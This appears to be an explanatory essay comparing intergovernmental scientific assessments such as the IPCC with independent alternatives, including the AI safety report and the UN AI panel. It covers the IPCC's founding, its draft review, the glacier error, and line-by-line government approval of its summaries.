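# Should governments run scientific assessments? Intergovernmental panels and their independent alternatives

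## What a scientific assessment is, and what makes one intergovernmental

A scientific assessment is an organised judgement by a group of experts of what existing research shows about a question that matters for policy. The experts read the published studies, decide how far to trust them, and write down their conclusions and how sure they are of them. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Its member governments, now 195, choose the subjects, nominate many of the authors, and go through the summary of each report line by line before publication. Other assessments come from academies of science, research groups and expert panels that don't need governments to approve their text.

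Climate scientists and officials have argued for more than thirty years about whether governments should have such a large part in climate assessments. The same question keeps coming up in other fields. In 2012 governments founded IPBES, a body similar to the IPCC, for biodiversity. Hulme and De Pryck, in *Why the Need for This Book?*, list regular calls for more such bodies, on subjects including antimicrobial resistance, migration, food systems and chemical waste. The question is now current for artificial intelligence, which has two international assessments: the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

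### What an assessment does and does not do

The word "assessment" can refer to an organisation, the process it runs, or the document it produces (Târziu 2024, *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*). Someone who calls an IPCC assessment political may therefore mean the organisation, which is plainly political because it is a body of governments, or the findings, which is a much more serious accusation.

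A scientific assessment synthesises existing research, whereas original research produces new measurements, experiments or models. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), the essence of a lead author's task is to synthesise the available literature. Some assessments have also included new research. Târziu gives the examples of an international scientific committee that presented new research in its 1986 assessment and the American acid rain programme, which combined new research with a survey of earlier work in 1991. International bodies now usually limit their assessments to existing research, as the UN AI Panel's mandate does.

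A systematic review also works from existing studies, but its authors fix a narrow question and a set of search rules in advance, so a second team following the same rules should find much the same papers. That isn't possible for a question like "what will a warmer climate do to us, and what are the options?", because the evidence comes from many disciplines in many forms, and somebody has to judge how it fits together. IPCC authors must set out rival views that have significant scientific support and use a standard vocabulary for how certain they are. Their conclusions still depend heavily on judgement, which is why people care so much about who makes those judgements.

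Advice to a single government differs again, because it serves one set of decision-makers, who can accept or ignore it. Such advice may not settle a question even within that country. In 1983 two American bodies published assessments of climate change. The National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies, stressed the uncertainties and advised waiting, while the Environmental Protection Agency described potentially catastrophic consequences. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, lists this disagreement as one of the causes of the IPCC, for reasons explained below.

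Finally, a scientific assessment differs from a policy recommendation. The governing principles of the IPCC (2013) require its reports to be neutral on policy but allow them to deal with facts that bear on particular policies. By contrast, a group of climate experts meeting at Bellagio in Italy in 1987 proposed that policymakers cap warming at 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise at between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. How fast a rise people should tolerate, unlike how fast the sea will rise, is not a scientific question, and Agrawala judged that scientists were not qualified to answer it.

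### Why governments created the IPCC

By the time governments founded the IPCC, scientists had already reached a consensus on warming, and an expert group existed to advise on it. The founding is therefore a good case for studying what governments thought their own involvement would add.

In the early 1980s the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a non-governmental federation, the International Council of Scientific Unions, ran workshops at Villach in Austria. Participants in the 1985 workshop, attending in their personal capacities, agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a rise in global mean temperature greater than any in human history. They also urged scientists and policymakers to start exploring policies together. Mostafa Tolba, the director of UNEP, had just overseen a first treaty on the ozone layer and wanted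 one for climate. He began consultations and wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz.

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two experts to it. The six members had excellent credentials, but the group had no budget, no specified list of issues and no duty to report, even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group, later told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member eventually got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for two workshops, which produced the Bellagio limits.

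Meanwhile the American agencies were arguing over Tolba's letter. The Department of Energy objected to basing a treaty on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects it also objected because its own climate assessment was competing with Villach for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to help resolve the contentious science first. An intergovernmental assessment gave every side something. The Department of Energy's officials could take part, the White House gained time, and the supporters of a treaty got a process that might lead to one.

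The American position shaped two WMO resolutions in May and June 1987, the second of which called for an "intergovernmental mechanism". UNEP became joint sponsor because WMO lacked expertise on policy responses, but the Americans did not want Tolba to handle climate as he had handled ozone. The IPCC held its first plenary, the meeting of all its member governments, in November 1988, with Bolin in the chair. The decisive resolution came a full year before the big Toronto conference and the hot summer of 1988, so those events could not have brought about the IPCC, as is often claimed.

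Agrawala thinks climate science in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the science behind that year's ozone treaty. But he considers the Villach findings "not politically sufficient", because a serious response to climate change would reach into the energy sector of every economy, the Villach experts came mostly from rich countries and represented no government, and no coalition of influential states was pushing for a treaty. His account draws on documents and on interviews with people who were there, and he had worked for the IPCC himself in 1994–95. That makes it a strong source on who wanted what in 1987, though a weaker one on what would have happened had governments stayed out.

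Governments made the IPCC intergovernmental before they settled how closely they would control the text of its reports. They approved the summaries of the first reports in 1990, but they did not write into the rules until June 1993 that every report would have a summary subject to line-by-line approval.

### Six places where a government can take hold

"Intergovernmental" therefore covers several separate powers, and a government can have some of them without the rest.

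Commissioning and scope is the easiest to overlook because it isn't visible in the finished text. At the IPCC, a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the plenary then decides whether to produce the report and what it will cover. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN AI Panel, member states confined the panel's work to the non-military domain, so its 40 experts have no mandate to assess AI in weapons.

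Governments have more influence over IPCC authorship at the nomination stage than at selection, whereas they formally make the final decision on membership of the UN AI Panel. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, an elected group of officers, then selects from the nominees and may add people known through their publications. For the UN AI Panel, CGTN (2026) reported more than 2,600 applications to an open call. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40, and governments voted on it in the General Assembly.

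A lack of money can keep an assessment from being useful, as the six advisers of 1986 found. WMO and UNEP jointly hold the IPCC's trust fund under financial procedures that the IPCC (1996) adopted, and the plenary agrees each report's budget. The IPCC does not pay its authors. According to Agrawala, almost half of the fund's yearly spending in the 1990s went on travel to meetings for experts from developing countries. The UN AI Panel gets secretariat support from existing UN resources. It also receives voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors, who must agree to have their gifts made public.

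Reviewing drafts lets governments comment on a report without deciding what it says. Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must take account of the comments, but they still write the text. The UN AI Panel's terms do not provide for government review of drafts, but its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear views.

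A government can block a sentence when the text comes up for approval. In the IPCC, governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section, and "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present. Most of the dispute about the IPCC is over the line-by-line approval of that summary. In the UN AI Panel, the experts decide on the text. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

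An assessment's timetable matters because a report can come too late for the governments that need it. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who chaired the climate treaty talks, publicly complained that the IPCC had moved a workshop on the treaty's objective from April to October, when his negotiators were due to meet in August. The General Assembly avoided that problem for AI by asking for one report a year and tying it to an annual meeting of governments. But this schedule means the UN AI Panel has to work quickly. Its members began their term on 12 February 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

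The table compares these two bodies with three others. The ozone panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Academies differ from country to country, so their column shows what American academies usually do when a government agency asks for a study.

| | IPCC | Ozone treaty's panels | National academy | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
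|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and scope | Governments in plenary | Treaty parties | Agency and academy agree the task | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it | General Assembly |
| Authors | Governments and observers nominate, Bureau selects | Parties endorse co-chairs, who recruit authors | Academy | Chair recruits writers | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
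| Money | Mostly governments, through a trust fund | Mostly governments and public agencies | The agency | UK government | UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| Review of drafts | Experts, then experts and governments | Experts | Outside experts whom the academy picks | Outside experts and advisers whom governments nominate | No government review in its terms |
| Approval of text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel | Academy | Chair and writers | The panel |
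| Timetable | Governments in plenary | Parties, at least every four years | Contract with the agency | Follows the AI summits | General Assembly, yearly |

Government control is heavy near the top of nearly every column. In all five cases, public authorities ask for the work and pay for most of it. The bodies differ in how much control governments have over the drafts and the final text, and only at the IPCC do governments approve the wording. Since governments are already involved in all five, a general argument for involving them adds little. The contested claim is that they must have a say in the wording.

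### Independent of whom?

The word "independent" also needs defining. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the UN AI Panel's members would be independent of any government, company or institution, CGTN reported. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the 40 members as coming from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. These statements can both be true only if "independent" means that members serve in a personal capacity and take instructions from nobody. That kind of independence is valuable, but it is much weaker than having no ties.

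Most people use "independent" to mean independent of states, which is a matter of degree, as the table shows. A body can be independent of states without being independent of industry, and vice versa. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the UN AI Panel to have the same affiliation, which stops one company from filling the seats but doesn't limit the total number of members from companies. It also required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, though disclosure only informs readers of a conflict and doesn't remove it.

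The organisation that hosts the experts can also influence them through staff, meeting dates and access, even if no one gives improper instructions. The advisory group of 1986 was independent of governments, but one close observer compared its six members to private consultants to the heads of the three sponsoring bodies, and one of those heads was campaigning for a treaty. The UN General Assembly partly addressed this problem by barring UN employees from the AI panel, but it left the secretariat inside the UN.

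The hardest kind of independence to secure is independence from the members' own beliefs and public positions. Many who attended the 1987 workshops thought beforehand that the climate called for aggressive action, and the workshops produced limits that the science could not support. Officials have the same problem, as the Department of Energy did when it criticized Villach while it had its own assessment to protect. Disclosure forms can identify shares and salaries, but people don't list their convictions on them, and the people who know most about a subject usually have convictions about it.

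These kinds of independence can also conflict. The American officials who designed the IPCC reduced the control of one host, Tolba's UNEP, partly by giving governments more control.

### Necessary for what, and better than what?

People who say that government involvement is necessary may have any of three aims in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

One possible aim is a correct summary of the science. Villach suggests that this doesn't require government involvement, since scientists with no government mandate got the main point right in 1985. A second aim is a summary that governments know about. The advisory group failed badly at this, because policymakers had little idea what it was doing, but a duty to report and a budget for meetings might have solved the problem without giving anyone a veto over sentences. A third aim is a summary that governments treat as common ground,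 so that a delegation that dislikes the conclusions cannot reopen the science during treaty talks. This aim is the most demanding and best fits the founders' reasoning. The Department of Energy objected to the standing of the Villach authors, and better science from the same people would not have answered that objection.

Whether government involvement is desirable depends on the alternative, and the choice of comparison can decide the answer in advance. The IPCC looks superb next to the 1986 advisory group, but that group lacked money, staff, a mandate and an audience as well as government involvement, so its failure cannot show which of these mattered most. A fairer comparison would be with a well-funded panel that had a clear mandate, a duty to report to governments, and full control of its own text. Nobody tried that for climate. The ozone assessments of the 1980s came closer, with little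 government involvement and few procedural rules, and a treaty followed. Agrawala argues that climate could not have gone the same way, because fossil fuels matter far more to economies than the ozone-destroying chemicals did. If that is right, as it may well be, the case for government control depends on the stakes of the subject and does not automatically extend to every field where a similar panel is proposed.

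### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Researchers who study assessments have standard terms for what makes one effective. Cash, Clark and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when it has credibility, legitimacy and salience (relevance). An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines these terms more fully. Information is credible to people who think it meets scientific standards. It is legitimate to people who think the process behind it was unbiased and took fair account of their values and concerns. It is salient to people if it bears on a choice they face and comes in time for them to use it.

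All of these are judgements by an audience, so governments can disagree about whether the same report has them. Credibility also differs from correctness, because most ministers cannot check a climate model. They judge by proxies such as who took part, which organisation backed the work, and whether that organisation has been right before.

Cash and colleagues also hold that an assessment will probably fail if it falls below the threshold for any one of these qualities, however well it does on the others. Their example of too little relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. The parties to the biodiversity treaty had little interest in the questions its authors chose, and largely ignored the answers. Their example of too little legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved. Bolin took the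 objection seriously, and told a colleague soon after becoming chairman that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. Attendance by countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, then rose. Agrawala counts 14 of them at the first plenary in 1988, 48 by 1990 and 98 by 1995.

The scheme is based mainly on studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. It includes thresholds but cannot specify where they lie, and it cannot predict whether a given panel will succeed. It is more useful for sorting out complaints, since "the models are poor", "nobody asked us" and "this came a year late" call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can aggravate another. Involving officials helps the experts ask useful questions, but it can also make the answers look like the product of bargaining. The IPCC has had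 both effects. Agrawala credits its intergovernmental status with giving it a standing that no rival assessment had, but also reports that many people regarded its summaries as politically negotiated, which at times undermined their credibility.

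## How drafts are reviewed, and what review can catch

Governments approve the wording of only the summary of an IPCC report, so the main check on the long chapters is review, in which outsiders read drafts and send written comments that the authors must answer. Governments also comment, and one argument for involving them is that their comments improve the reports. A bad mistake in the 2007 report led people to go back through the review comments, which give good evidence of what the reviewers of one passage noticed and missed.

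### From first draft to final comments

The IPCC divides each assessment among three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Each group takes its own report through the same steps. In *Peer Review*, Edwards describes those steps from experience as a first-time lead author on the physical science report of the IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest it has completed.

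The authors start with a rough draft that only they comment on. The next draft goes out for eight weeks of expert review, which is open to almost anyone who registers, since the IPCC rejects only people who show no relevant qualification. Some of the most active reviewers in Edwards's round had only self-published work, such as blog posts, but he says they occasionally spotted significant errors.

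Government officials join the review at the second draft. They comment on the same terms as the experts and may not write any part of the chapters. After another revision, governments receive the final draft and send written comments on the summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it.

Authors must respond to every comment on their chapters, and if they reject one they must explain why. Usual reasons are that the comment is outside the report's scope or that the reviewer gave no published evidence. Since the 2007 assessment the IPCC has put the drafts, comments and responses on its website once the work is over. (By contrast, the US Department of Energy issued a climate report in 2025 with no open review beforehand.)

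The three reports of the sixth assessment received 199,630 comments. Edwards found answering comments much harder than he had expected, partly because authors keep rewriting while the IPCC's staff collect and format the comments. By the time the authors receive them, many refer to text that has already changed. He still thinks expert review "dramatically improved" the draft.

Each chapter also has two or more review editors, senior scientists who check that the authors have taken the comments seriously and described real controversies fairly. The IPCC created the role in 1999, three years after critics accused it of corrupting peer review because an author had revised a chapter after the final meeting with governments. Edwards considers the charge plainly untrue, but the dispute showed that the rules were unclear about when review ended.

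Review editors vary in how well they do the job. Of the three on Edwards's chapter, one was exceptionally diligent and the other two less so. All three had day jobs and a technical chapter of 100,000 words to oversee. A review editor for the 2007 impacts report missed the deadline for signing off its technical summary. In a letter that the IPCC (2008) kept with the other sign-offs, this editor apologised for having been "overwhelmed by the mass of review comments".

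### Why this is not journal peer review

At a scientific journal, an editor picks the referees, reads their advice and can reject a paper over its authors' objections. Nobody can reject an IPCC chapter during review. Reviewers can only recommend changes, including removing a statement or a whole topic. Review editors can press the lead authors to respond properly, but the lead authors have the final say on what their chapter contains. The working group's co-chairs, who are responsible for producing the report, also choose its review editors.

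Assessment reviewers mostly check whether the authors have considered all the relevant research and described it accurately, whereas journal referees check whether a new result is sound. This should make assessment review good at finding omissions. It is less suited to judging the quality of a cited source, and the IPCC mostly relies on journals to have done that already.

Much of the material that IPCC reports cite was never reviewed by a journal. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that in the third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science report, 59% in the impacts report and only 36% in the report on cutting emissions. The rest included "gray literature" such as agency reports, company data and conference papers. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010), the policy scholar David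 Victor says that banning gray literature would be a mistake, because government reports and raw measurements of glaciers often never appear in journals. But IPCC authors who use it have to check its quality themselves, and in 2007 the team that wrote the chapter on Asia did not.

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

That chapter in the impacts report gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The Conversation's *Two thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost* reports more recent projections that the region will lose a third to a half of its glacier ice by 2100 if the world cuts its emissions, and two thirds if it doesn't.

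The date goes back to a remark by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, which *New Scientist* reported in 1999. Hasnain never repeated it in a peer-reviewed journal and later called it "speculative", according to a passage by the journalist Fred Pearce reproduced on Skeptical Science. The conservation group WWF used the date in a 2005 report, which the IPCC authors cited. The year may also have been miscopied, since an older report had given 2350. Christopher Field of the IPCC confirmed to MIT Technology Review that *New Scientist* was one of the sources, but did not confirm that the older report was another.

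The IPCC draft that reviewers read in 2006 cited no source for the claim that the Himalayan glaciers would probably be gone by 2035. The passage also contradicted itself. It gave the glaciers' area as three million hectares (30,000 square kilometres) and, a few lines later, as 500,000 square kilometres. It also said they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035.

Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The table gives the main comments on the second draft and the authors' replies. The first four comments come from the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006). The last, on the draft summary for policymakers, comes from the InterAcademy Council.

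| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Give rates of retreat from outside Asia, to show that Himalayan glaciers really are shrinking faster | Section revised |
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | Why 100,000 square kilometres, if the glaciers will disappear? | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Very large glaciers in the Karakoram, in the west, may be growing; see these papers | Could not get hold of the papers, will consider them for the final version |
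| Clair Hanson, IPCC staff | Only one reference in the whole section | More references added |
| Government of India | A very drastic conclusion, which "should have a supporting reference otherwise should be deleted" | Boxes removed, regional statements reworded and shortened |

None of these reviewers wrote that the 2035 date was wrong. Saltz noticed that two sentences were inconsistent. Fowler had the most relevant knowledge, but commented on a later sentence about the cause of the retreat. No expert comment on that page mentions that the glaciers' stated size increases almost seventeenfold from one paragraph to the next. A glacier specialist would probably have noticed, but the IPCC's glacier specialists were in the physical science group, whose report did not contain the 2035 date, as The Independent pointed out.

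Hanson's request for references may even have done some harm. The passage in the published chapter cites the WWF report, so the authors could say they had dealt with the comment, and the claim looked better supported although the evidence was no better.

They were also struggling with the chapter as a whole, which was nine pages too long, had few or no references in several sections, and had drawn 1,553 comments over the two rounds. In the same IPCC file, the co-chairs and their staff criticized the authors for not paying proper attention to the earlier reviews. The authors replied, "Hopefully addressed this time".

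India's comment is the best evidence in this case for government review. The official asked the right question, and the 2035 date does not appear in the published summary. But the authors described their changes as rewording and shortening, and nobody applied the objection to the chapter. Part of the paragraph also stayed in the technical summary, a longer digest for specialists. The IPCC (2010) acknowledged this in a statement and regretted that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The statement came more than a month after the mistake became widely known, and it did not say outright that the date was wrong.

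### What the academies found

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the chair of the IPCC, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council appointed a committee of twelve, chaired by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, with Roseanne Diab of the Academy of Science of South Africa as vice-chair. Its other members included the atmospheric chemist Mario Molina and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe.

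The committee met three times between May and July and finished in August. It heard from the IPCC's critics and leaders, took views from more than 400 people, and sent its draft to twelve outside reviewers. It examined the IPCC's procedures but not the climate science itself, so we can't use its work to estimate how many other mistakes the 2007 report contained.

The InterAcademy Council judged the process "successful overall" and found that many of the faults came from people not following existing rules. The rules required authors to assess unreviewed sources critically and flag them in the reference list, but the committee found few flagged sources in the 2007 reports. In the glacier case, it blamed the authors for not considering Saltz's and Fowler's comments carefully, and the review editors for not making sure they did. Two papers that Fowler pointed to would at least have made the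 authors more cautious.

Almost everyone the committee consulted wanted stronger review editors. The committee recommended that review editors use their full authority and summarize the most important issues soon after the comments come in. Authors would then answer those issues in detail and other substantive comments briefly, and would not have to reply to editorial ones. This was meant to give serious objections like Fowler's more attention than minor corrections.

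The committee was harsher about how the authors had expressed uncertainty. Each working group had used a different scale. The impacts group mostly used one on which "high confidence" meant about an eight-in-ten chance of being correct, and it had applied that scale to some claims with little evidence behind them. One such claim was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020. This claim rested on a few unpublished studies, and the words "up to" make it very hard for the claim to be wrong. Other statements gave no date or amount of warming, so nobody could show them to be false.

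The committee wanted every group to state how much evidence there was and how much the experts agreed. It said authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and should explain where the numbers came from. For key results, it recommended collecting each expert's probabilities by a structured method (formal expert elicitation) where practical, because informal discussion aimed at consensus tends to understate the chance of extreme outcomes.

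The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair or authors. Critics had raised concerns that its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, advised energy companies and sat on their boards. The InterAcademy Council's review committee did not investigate those concerns, but it called for a rigorous policy covering everyone directly involved in preparing the reports. It also suggested looking at whether authors or review editors would be judging their own research. The committee thought the chair's two-term limit, about twelve years, was too long. It recommended a single term for the chair and the working group co-chairs, an elected executive director, and an executive committee that included people from outside the IPCC.

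The IPCC set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Edwards writes that it has adopted the changes the academies recommended, but his own account gives some reason to doubt this. In the sixth assessment, authors still had to respond to every comment, and staff made them go back to any they had missed. The number of comments had more than doubled since the 2007 assessment, which received about 90,000.

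### What officials add, and what they can't

Governments play a smaller part in the review than the word "intergovernmental" suggests. They sent 4,047 of the 14,873 comments (27%) on the second draft of the 2007 impacts report. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* page, comments on that report came from 1,181 experts and 41 governments. The IPCC had 194 member governments by 2010, so only about a fifth seem to have commented.

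Many of the governments that did comment made useful points. In comments recorded by the IPCC, one government said the first chapter had left out the increase in potentially toxic cyanobacteria, and another complained that the methods chapter did not describe how researchers assess people's capacity to adapt. Officials may know about national statistics and agency reports that an author abroad would never find.

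Governments are also the intended readers of the summary, so they are well placed to say when it is unclear or unhelpful. In the IPCC (2007) comments on the final draft, Australia suggested wording of the form "if a warming of 2°C were dangerous, then avoiding it would require the following cuts". A minister can use a sentence like that and still decide what counts as dangerous.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from governments themselves. The US Climate Change Science Program's *U.S. Government Review* (2006) invited comments on the draft through a public notice, and some other governments also passed the draft to experts in their own countries. A biologist could easily have made the remark about cyanobacteria, and might have sent it in as an expert reviewer. Nobody has compared the number of errors that remain in similar chapters with and without government comments.

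Being an official doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a scientific finding is true. India's reviewer could see that a drastic claim had no reference, but recognising that the 2035 date was absurd took someone who knew how fast large glaciers melt. Some government reviewers have that kind of knowledge, but Edwards notes that others don't and that all of them represent their countries' interests, which makes them odd "peers". China told the climate treaty's scientific body that it "attaches great importance to government review" (UNFCCC 2008). This is evidence that governments value being consulted, which is a separate argument from whether their review improves quality.

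Government review probably makes the reports somewhat clearer and more complete. But this is a weak argument for giving governments power over the text, because a panel that decides its own wording could ask officials for the same comments and ignore the bad ones.

The InterAcademy Council, which worked out how the glacier error happened, was independent of governments in that none of them approved its findings. It did depend on public money. UNEP signed a contract for $950,000, WMO and seven governments contributed, and one of the twelve members came from Malaysia's science ministry. Useful criticism also came from within government. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which like the council had not produced the 2007 report, observed that the report's summary dwelt more on harmful impacts than the chapters did, an approach the governments present had agreed to.

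The committee recognised that its own proposals would not make review truly independent, because the co-chairs would still pick the review editors. For review to be independent, someone with no part in writing the report would have to appoint them, as a standing committee does at the American academies. The committee suggested either a small group of experts under the new executive committee or an international scientific body, though it was not sure that any existing body had both the standing and the capacity.

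## Line-by-line approval by governments

Governments can influence an IPCC report by commenting on drafts, but any one of them can also keep a sentence out of the summary by withholding approval, because a sentence passes only when no government still objects to it. People who have taken part in approval sessions disagree sharply about them. Chris Field, an ecologist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts, calls the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The economist Robert Stavins, an author of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, asked in an essay a few days after its approval whether the process was broken.

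### From the screen to the gavel

About fifty authors write the summary and revise it after two rounds of government comments. They have roughly two weeks for the last revision, according to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), and governments often receive the result only a day or even an hour before the meeting. The chairs think hard about this timing because delegates can prepare stronger objections if they get the text early, but may open the session by complaining if they get it late.

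A session normally lasts about five days, and delegations sit in alphabetical order by country. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in the sixth assessment. Staff project the text on a large screen and mark the sentence under discussion in yellow. The authors responsible for it join the chair on the podium and explain the evidence for it. Delegates ask questions and propose changes, and the authors accept them, refuse them or offer other wording. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence turns green. If the argument drags on, the chair can "park" the sentence, which turns purple, and come back to it later.

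Small groups handle the hardest sentences. When only a few delegations are unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, which meets in a separate room and can take days. Two delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The wording then returns to the plenary, where any delegation can reopen it. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia's delegates missed one of these small-group meetings and then objected to what the others had agreed.

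A dispute from February 2022 went through nearly every stage. The draft summary on impacts warned about "overshoot", meaning letting warming pass 1.5°C for some decades before bringing it back down. China's delegation objected that there was too little data to assess this, and that overshoot was not only about 1.5°C. (The 2015 Paris Agreement names both 1.5°C and 2°C.) A contact group led by Switzerland and Ghana met over four days without agreeing. When the plenary returned to the issue on the last day, only China still objected, and delegates discussed recording its dissent in a footnote. They couldn't agree on whether to name China, so they settled on caveats.

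One sentence now opens with the caveat that model studies of overshoot are limited. A new footnote explains why the authors had high confidence despite limited evidence, and "above 1.5°C" became "e.g., above 1.5°C". China also tried and failed to soften that section's headline statement, which still warns of additional severe risks if warming passes 1.5°C, even temporarily.

### What the authors can refuse

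Any change to the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the authors decide whether it is. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that the IPCC could not override the authors without exposing itself to severe criticism. This rule stops delegates from adding claims that the chapters don't contain. It is less effective at stopping them from shifting the emphasis, because each working group's report has more than a thousand pages and usually contains something to support a different emphasis.

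The rule also doesn't let authors keep a sentence that they consider important. Because the authors and every government can each reject a wording, a sentence that both sides care about may have no version that passes. In that case, IPCC procedure allows the summary or the minutes to record the differing views. Governments hate being named in a footnote, which gives the chair some leverage. In Madrid, Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it was about to become the only country named in a footnote.

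Governments can also agree to delete a passage, and they are more likely to do so late in the week, when time is short. Authors can do little about this except threaten to leave. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalled that when the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and reached agreement the next day.

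Governments accept the chapters only as a whole, so material deleted from the summary stays in the chapters, but far fewer people read them. Authors told Hughes that usually only reviewers, other researchers and students read a whole chapter, while ministers, journalists and treaty negotiators use the summary.

### Counting the changes

Most writing about approval is anecdotal. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) tried to measure the effect of approval. For each of the eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014, it compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the version they approved.

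All eight summaries grew, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518. In six of the summaries, governments deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 47 per 100 in the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 per 100 in the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, and participants remember both sessions as unusually bitter.

These figures cover all changes made after governments received the draft, including the authors' own rewriting. For one summary, the 2014 one on impacts, the researchers separated the authors' earlier changes from those made at the plenary by adding the version that the authors brought there. They split the differences into the smallest changes they could, 886 in all. Mach gave each change two purposes from a list of eleven, Freeman checked them, and they resolved their disagreements together.

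The authors had made 598 of the changes, about two thirds, before the plenary began. The remaining 288 came during the plenary but accounted for 46% of the added length. The table shows each main purpose as a share of all purposes assigned at each stage.

| Purpose of the change | Before the plenary | During the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
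| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

During approval, delegates mostly wanted more examples, more explanation and more detail on what a finding meant for policy. They much less often changed how strongly a statement was qualified.

On a standard readability formula based on the length of words and sentences, half of the summaries became easier to read and half became harder. Mach and colleagues also used software to measure cohesion. Seven of the eight summaries improved in how clearly they connected words and ideas, and five in their use of linking words such as "because". On several measures, the final versions were about as readable as summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, although they contained more jargon. *Defogging Climate Change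 Communication*, which draws on one author's experience of writing for the IPCC, suggests that repeated revision makes the text harder to read because authors avoid clear statements that might attract criticism. Neither paper could compare an approved summary with one that the same authors had finished without governments.

Field co-chaired the IPCC group that produced the 2014 summary on impacts, and Mach and Mastrandrea were among the summary's editors. They chose to code that summary for the study because they knew it best, which helped them understand why people had made each change. But they were also judging a process they had helped to run, and the session they studied went fairly well.

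A more serious problem is that none of the eleven categories covers political motives. If a government wanted a phrase changed to protect its position in treaty talks, the coders would have had to label the change "balance", "emphasis" or "policy relevance". The study is therefore good evidence of how much governments changed and at what stage, but not of how often they were protecting their own interests.

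### What governments cut in Berlin

Those interests conflicted, for example, at the April 2014 session in Berlin on that year's emissions report. Governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had to cut their emissions, and the negotiators were arguing about whether to keep that division.

The authors had drafted text and figures that grouped countries by income. According to Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, this material showed that emissions had levelled off in industrialised countries over the previous decade but had grown rapidly in upper-middle-income countries. It also showed how much the industrialised countries had contributed in the past, so each side could find something to dislike.

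The dispute had already appeared in the written comments. Developed countries complained that "developing" was too broad a category and wanted more about present and future emissions. Developing countries wanted more about historical responsibility. A contact group failed to resolve the dispute in three days. Governments then deleted the income-group figures (four by Hughes's count, three by Mach's) and the accompanying text. The countries that opposed the grouping said they were worried that negotiators would use it in the treaty talks. In the same session, governments cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

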